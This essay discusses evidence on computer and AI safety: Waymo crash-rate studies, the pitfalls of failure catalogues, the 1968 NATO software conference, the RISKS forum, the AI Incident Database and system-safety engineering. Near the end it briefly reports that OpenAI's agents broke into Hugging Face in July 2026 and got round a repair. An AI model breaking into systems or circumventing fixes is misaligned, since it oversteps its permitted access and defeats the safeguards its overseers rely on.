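Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, have since matched the human drivers by hour and day as well. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a traffic safety journal has accepted this peer-reviewed study. People crash more often per mile late at night, when many drivers are tired or drunk, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for Waymo as for people. A benchmark that ignores the time therefore compares Waymo with people doing easier driving. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that over 127 million miles, Waymo was involved in 359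 fewer injury crashes than expected from the matched benchmark. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 of that difference.

Waymo's own researchers carried out both studies, using mileage that Waymo supplied. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), still had to use Waymo's mileage in *Rise of the machines*, but they made their own judgements about the crashes. They have submitted the study to a journal, and peer review is not yet complete.

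The IIHS researchers' main difficulty was that people and companies do not report the same crashes. Drivers do not report roughly half of their crashes to the police, while federal rules long required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers read accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving without a human driver.

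Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The judgement about calling the police was subjective, but a few doubtful cases would not change the result. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate. To reach that number, the researchers would have had to be wrong about 139 of the other 308 driverless Waymo crashes they had rejected as too minor, or nearly half. The police were involved in only 42 per cent of the crashes they marked "maybe", which also suggests that their standard was strict enough.

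Adjusting for crashes that people do not report also makes only a modest difference. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes an allowance for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that allowance, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74 per cent.

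Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes involving several companies' cars and estimated that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between how often driverless and human crashes injured someone. Having fewer people in danger is still a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but it could disappear if empty taxis add enough traffic.

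The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes, and their wording can mislead. Jang had a language model read these accounts to decide which car had hit the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on where the cars made contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other, but the model's answer matched in only seven. IIHS also relied on the written accounts and concluded that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars had hit another car from behind twice and been hit from behind 13 times. That is a ratio of 0.15, compared with 1 for human drivers. Jang obtained a similar ratio, 0.12, for driverless cars from the contact data, so the companies' wording probably did not create the pattern.

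Insurance claims are another check, because the people who file them have no reason to make Waymo look good. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving the newest cars. Newer cars with better brakes or warning systems therefore do not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

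None of these comparisons covers driverless cars in general. Most companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise may have been much less safe than Waymo, or Waymo may have had better luck. A company with a good record also has more reason to publish its figures, so Waymo may well be safer than average.

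The evidence about the worst cases is much thinner. In the areas and years IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo cars were involved in none over 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of the same result. Past crash rates also can't rule out a fault that affects the whole fleet. If a bad software update made every car misread the same road sign, the crashes could all happen on one day.

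The average is still a good reason to prefer Waymo's cars to human drivers in the places where they operate. Thousands of crashes spread over time are no less harmful than the same number on one day, and waiting for proof about the rarest disasters would mean accepting ordinary crashes in the meantime. But a regulator could reasonably accept this argument and still require Waymo to release its software to a few cars first.

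### What lists of failures leave out

Most evidence about computers and error comes from collections of failures. One of the best known is by the computer scientist Peter Neumann (2015), who ran an online forum on computer risks and published highlights from it for many years. Such a collection can show that a kind of failure is possible, but to show that it is more common with computers, researchers would also have to count how often the computer worked and find out how often people fail at the same job.

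In *Computer-related accidental death*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994) asked how safe computer systems are and examined what an empirical study of fatal accidents involving them would require. Before looking at the data, he had to define "death", "accidental", "computer" and "related". "Related" is especially difficult. The Therac-25's software clearly contributed to patients' deaths, but Air France 447 had a mixture of causes and is harder to classify. A count of every accident in which a computer played some part will be far larger than a count of those caused by bad code.

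MacKenzie therefore separated physical causes, software errors and problems in how people and computers interact. He divided the last group into medical, military, aviation, robot and other industrial accidents. These distinctions matter for prevention because a programmer can fix faulty code but may be unable to fix a confusing division of work between a pilot and an autopilot.

He also called for systematic collection of data. But even a complete list of deaths would leave out everyone computers had saved. If an automatic warning prevents ten crashes and causes one, only the one it caused appears on the list. The number of deaths could also be low because of what he called "self-negating prophecies", meaning predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If engineers believe computers are dangerous and take great care with them, few people may die, partly because of the critics'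 warnings. It would then be unfair to use the low number as proof that the critics had exaggerated.

Crash counts can badly mislead readers who don't know how many miles the cars drove. According to the IIHS, the number of driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to count rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024. But Waymo drove more than four times as many miles in 2024, so its crash rate fell by about a third.

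A crash list also reflects how people compile it. In Jang's data, tow trucks removed only the driverless car after 791 crashes, and removed the other vehicle after 159. Companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, driverless cars seem to have more than ten times the human share of serious reversing accidents. If only tows of the other vehicle count, none of the driverless cars' reversing accidents are classed as serious.

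GAO's auditors in 1976 did not count how many payments a faulty program had made correctly, and neither their audit nor Sterling's survey of customers measured clerks doing the same work. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same general problem with driverless cars. Incident reports are useful for monitoring what goes wrong, but a comparison requires the number of incidents relative to the opportunities for them. The paper stresses that even then, the result depends on whether the people and the machines worked under similar conditions.

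Lists of failures are still useful for finding faults. A hospital that reads 50 reports of orders going to the wrong ward can fix the routing without knowing how many orders went to the right one. It needs that number, and the equivalent for paper orders, only to decide whether the computer was worth having.

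## How far the early warnings reached later thinking

Peter Neumann collected accounts of computer failures for more than 40 years, but they can prevent new failures only if the people building later systems have read them. Many failures of AI systems resemble problems that critics of computing described decades earlier, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the critics foresaw these failures or that anyone learned from them.

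### Three tests of anticipation

Three questions help to separate foresight from coincidence:

- *Mechanism*: did the writer explain how the harm would come about, or only warn that computers were dangerous?
- *Specificity*: could events have proved the claim wrong?
- *Transmission*: did later workers get the idea from that writer, directly or through someone else?

Suppose critics gave 200 vague warnings, each with a one in twenty chance of resembling some later event. About ten would look prophetic even if no critic had any foresight. Even a precise and correct warning may have had no influence, because later engineers may have worked out the same idea themselves.

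*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The case fits well with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine an imitation of the purpose people really want, though this doesn't show that the developers had heard of him. Reading him might not have helped them, since they were already worried about bias and still failed to see that the cost measure was the problem.

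Some early claims were specific enough to test. The General Accounting Office's 1976 claim that small errors become costly when repeated can be checked against an agency's accounts. Lisanne Bainbridge's claim that unused skills decay may have been partly wrong, since airline pilots who seldom flew by hand could still handle the controls fairly well.

### What the experts feared in 1968

In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists to Garmisch, in West Germany, to discuss software. The organisers chose the name "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline of other engineers. Naur and Randell (1969) edited the discussions as *Software Engineering* and printed many remarks under the speakers' names.

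Some of these remarks describe mechanisms behind the joke about computers. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, said that "the massive dissemination of error-loaded software is frightening". He feared repetition, because every copy of a program has the same fault. A participant named Graham said he understood that uncritical belief in a computer's results had contributed to a faulty aircraft design and several serious crashes. He did not identify the aircraft, so his example is hard to check.

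Others were more worried about what computers would soon control. Edward David and Alexander Fraser wrote that a malfunction could be a matter of life and death for individuals, for vehicles carrying hundreds of people and ultimately for nations. Brian Randell asked whether any existing system was good enough for people's lives to depend on it from second to second.

Few of these remarks are specific. David and Fraser could hardly have been wrong that a malfunction *can* kill people, since that is true however rarely one does. Ascher Opler of IBM came closer to a forecast when he said that he expected "probably an exponential growth of errors" as systems grew, but he did not say what to count. Another speaker estimated that Europe had about 10,000 computers and that the number was rising by 25 to 50 per cent a year. At those rates, Europe would have had between 93,000 and 577,000 computers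 ten years later. The total number of errors would then have grown exponentially even if each computer was no less reliable than before.

Several participants thought their colleagues were too gloomy. J. N. Buxton pointed out that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and Alan Perlis asked whether bad software was really that important to society. Naur and Randell told readers that the report tended to underemphasize the field's achievements.

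### Haigh's objection

Historians often describe the 1968 conference as the moment when the computing profession admitted to a "software crisis", in which programs were late, over budget and unreliable. This account could suggest that experts warned the industry and were ignored.

In his discussion paper *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that a small group promoted the label "software crisis" and that historians later gave it greater importance. The phrase appears only once in the 1968 report, in a comment by the editors. Dijkstra popularised it four years later in his Turing Award lecture. He blamed the crisis on companies that hired people who could not program well, and he wanted mathematically trained specialists to replace them. Albert Endres, who had been at Garmisch, later called the crisis an exaggeration that theorists had constructed to justify their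 work.

From 1988, historians treated the conference and the crisis as central to the history of software, and some stretched the term "crisis" to cover programming of every kind. One team even applied it to the difficulty of adapting programs to a non-Latin alphabet.

Haigh also examined who had attended, and found that 47 of the 56 people listed came from universities, government research centres or corporate research groups. In *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010), a second discussion paper, he adds that 28 of the 53 full participants had contributed to Algol, a programming language whose designers were then quarrelling over its next version. Nobody came from a corporate data processing department, the part of a company that ran its payroll and billing. At the time, "software" usually meant operating systems and programming tools rather than a firm's own payroll program.

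The conference is therefore poor evidence that computing experts foresaw the trouble with bills and pay cheques. Ken Kolence, one of the few participants from business, gave payroll as an example of an area with no crisis. Late and over-budget projects are also a different problem from amplification, which can only happen once a program is in use.

Even the quotations need some care, because the editors relied mainly on notes and position papers and rarely checked the tapes. Doug McIlroy, a participant from Bell Labs, is said to have called the result "a triumph of misapplied quotation". David and Fraser's remark about life and death is more reliable, because it came from a paper they had written beforehand.

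Haigh's objection concerns how many people raised the alarm, what they meant by it and why, not the quality of the programs. He accepts that nothing in the broad outline of the usual story is altogether false, and he found complaints about computers going back to the 1950s. His argument also does not affect the evidence from outside the conference, because the GAO's auditors and the Therac-25 investigators studied particular failures, and their findings do not depend on whether there was a crisis.

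### Warnings that failed

Anyone who judges the early critics only by their successes will overrate them, just as a list of computer failures makes computers look worse than they are.

Flying became much safer as airlines came to rely heavily on computers after 1968, so people who expected automation to make it deadlier on average were wrong. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger-mile since 1970. Computers need not have caused the improvement, which McGregor partly credits to the industry's habit of recording and studying accidents. At Garmisch, Randell had allowed that his fears might be excessive, calling his own view of automated air traffic control "perhaps over-pessimistic".

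Dijkstra made the bolder claim that the programmers of the day could not do the job well enough, and that the only hope was to replace them gradually with a better qualified generation. Companies did not hand programming over to mathematicians, and Haigh writes that other approaches largely displaced Dijkstra's agenda during the 1970s. Ordinary programmers went on to write the software that banks, airlines and hospitals now depend on. Dijkstra could have replied that they did not write it well enough, and the code that ruined Knight Capital would have been a good example. But "well enough" is such a flexible standard that it is hard to imagine what would have changed his mind.

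The millennium bug is much harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 1999 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99, which gives 64. A year later it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. People who warned about the bug explained how these errors would arise and when. Organisations spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed.

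The repairs may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may have been exaggerated. If the repairs did work, the warning was what Donald MacKenzie calls a self-negating prophecy, one that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. The best way to find out would be to compare organisations that made extensive repairs with similar ones that made few. *Man and Machine* (2013) uses the episode to show how hard it is to judge the risks of depending on computers.

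### From a newsletter to AI research

Neumann did more than anyone at Garmisch to keep a public record of computer mishaps. In 1976 he founded *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. According to the ACM's obituary, reposted as *RIP PGN (1932-2026) (Multics, RISKS)*, the newsletter's column on such mishaps led in 1985 to the RISKS Forum, an online mailing list that he moderated until April 2026.

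The forum began amid a dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its first issue combined a list of computer-related incidents with material on the plan, including objections from the computer scientist David Parnas, according to the index in Neumann's *RISKS-1.46* (1986). Parnas argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the shield. The United States never built the shield as Reagan had described it, so Parnas's warning was never tested. The second issue, Neumann's *RISKS-1.2* (1985), already had an item on risks in AI.

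At least one paper on AI safety draws on this work. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, reproduce a table from Neumann's 1994 book that lists ten sources of computer risk, from mistaken requirements to faulty upgrades. They also take their definition of failure from Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, and include that machine among their cases.

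Neumann's list reached Scott and Yampolskiy but had little influence on them. They found it too broad in some ways and too narrow in others, and devised their own scheme, which sorts failures by their consequences, how far people intended them, how easily people could have prevented them, and the stage of a product's life at which they arose. Neumann's list was also a limited guide to the argument behind the joke, because it covers where trouble starts but includes little on how repetition, speed or misplaced trust then makes the harm grow.

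The AI Incident Database, which McGregor introduced in 2020, looks at first like a direct descendant of RISKS. It collects published reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems and numbers each incident so that people can find every report about it. In one of McGregor's examples, a company planning an automatic translation feature searches for "translate" and finds a case in which a machine translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was arrested. The company can then decide to label its translations clearly as machine-generated.

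The database grew quickly. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), its editors put the total at more than 3,300 reports. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used 874 separate incidents downloaded in January 2025.

McGregor named two models for the database, the aviation industry's accident records and a public catalogue of security weaknesses in software, but did not present it as a successor to RISKS. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also identifies aviation as the inspiration. McGregor's founding paper does not cite Neumann, RISKS or Leveson, though he may have known of them. Yampolskiy, who had cited Neumann the year before, supplied some of the first incidents, so an informal link is possible. On the published evidence, however, the database resembles RISKS but did not come from it.

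McGregor wrote that the AI community had no formal system for learning from past mistakes. By then, a public forum for mistakes in computing more generally had existed for 35 years.

### System safety

Leveson's influence is easier to trace. She is a pioneer of system safety, and Dobbe (2025) uses her definition of it, "the management of hazards", in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The field's central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

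Engineers who use this approach start from the losses they want to prevent. They look for hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses, then try to redesign the system so that the hazards cannot arise, or add controls to deal with them. In the storeman's payroll, the loss was an overpayment and the hazard was a master file that listed the wrong grade for him. A check digit would have removed one cause of that hazard, but more reliable machines would not have helped.

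Some recent work on AI draws on this approach. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites Leveson and a study that applied STPA, her hazard analysis method, to the most advanced AI systems. Other ideas came from outside computing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risk at American nuclear plants.

Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. Kroll and colleagues criticise this practice because it can give a false sense of control. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, multiplying gives a rate of one in a million for both failing together. But if a single cause also disables both once in 10,000 uses, the real rate is about 100 times as high. A method borrowed from another industry therefore helps only if its new users also learn what that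 industry found out about its limits.

### Has AI safety ignored this work?

Kroll and colleagues think much of this knowledge has still not been learned. They argue that people concerned about AI safety often wrongly assume AI is too new for older safety concepts to apply, and cite works by Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also object to treating a model's test scores as proof that a system built around it is safe.

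Dobbe made a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced before a summit in Paris in February 2025. He thought it focused too much on technical remedies, such as making models more reliable, and too little on the organisations that use them. But he acknowledged that it recommended system-safety approaches, though not in its executive summary. The experts evidently knew of the older work, but Dobbe thought they gave it too little weight.

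*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses several authors who consider AI safety continuous with safety engineering, which is further evidence that the older research has not been entirely neglected. The three works that Kroll and colleagues cite cannot show how common the opposite assumption is. To find out, someone would need to count how many of a representative sample of AI safety papers used the older research where it was relevant.

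Part of the disagreement is about how much AI differs from earlier machines. Kroll and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and each side can cite that incident. OpenAI had missed warning signs and left out safeguards, much as organisations did before earlier disasters. But the agents also got round a repair, which a defective radiation machine would not do.

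A system-safety engineer could reply that designers have always failed to imagine everything a system might do, and that this is a reason to control the whole system. That is sound, but engineers still have to list hazards when nobody knows what behaviour a model has learned.

Better knowledge of the early warnings would not have prevented every failure. Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle but did not act on that knowledge. Likewise, the US Navy's own auditors had already warned it about its demand file.
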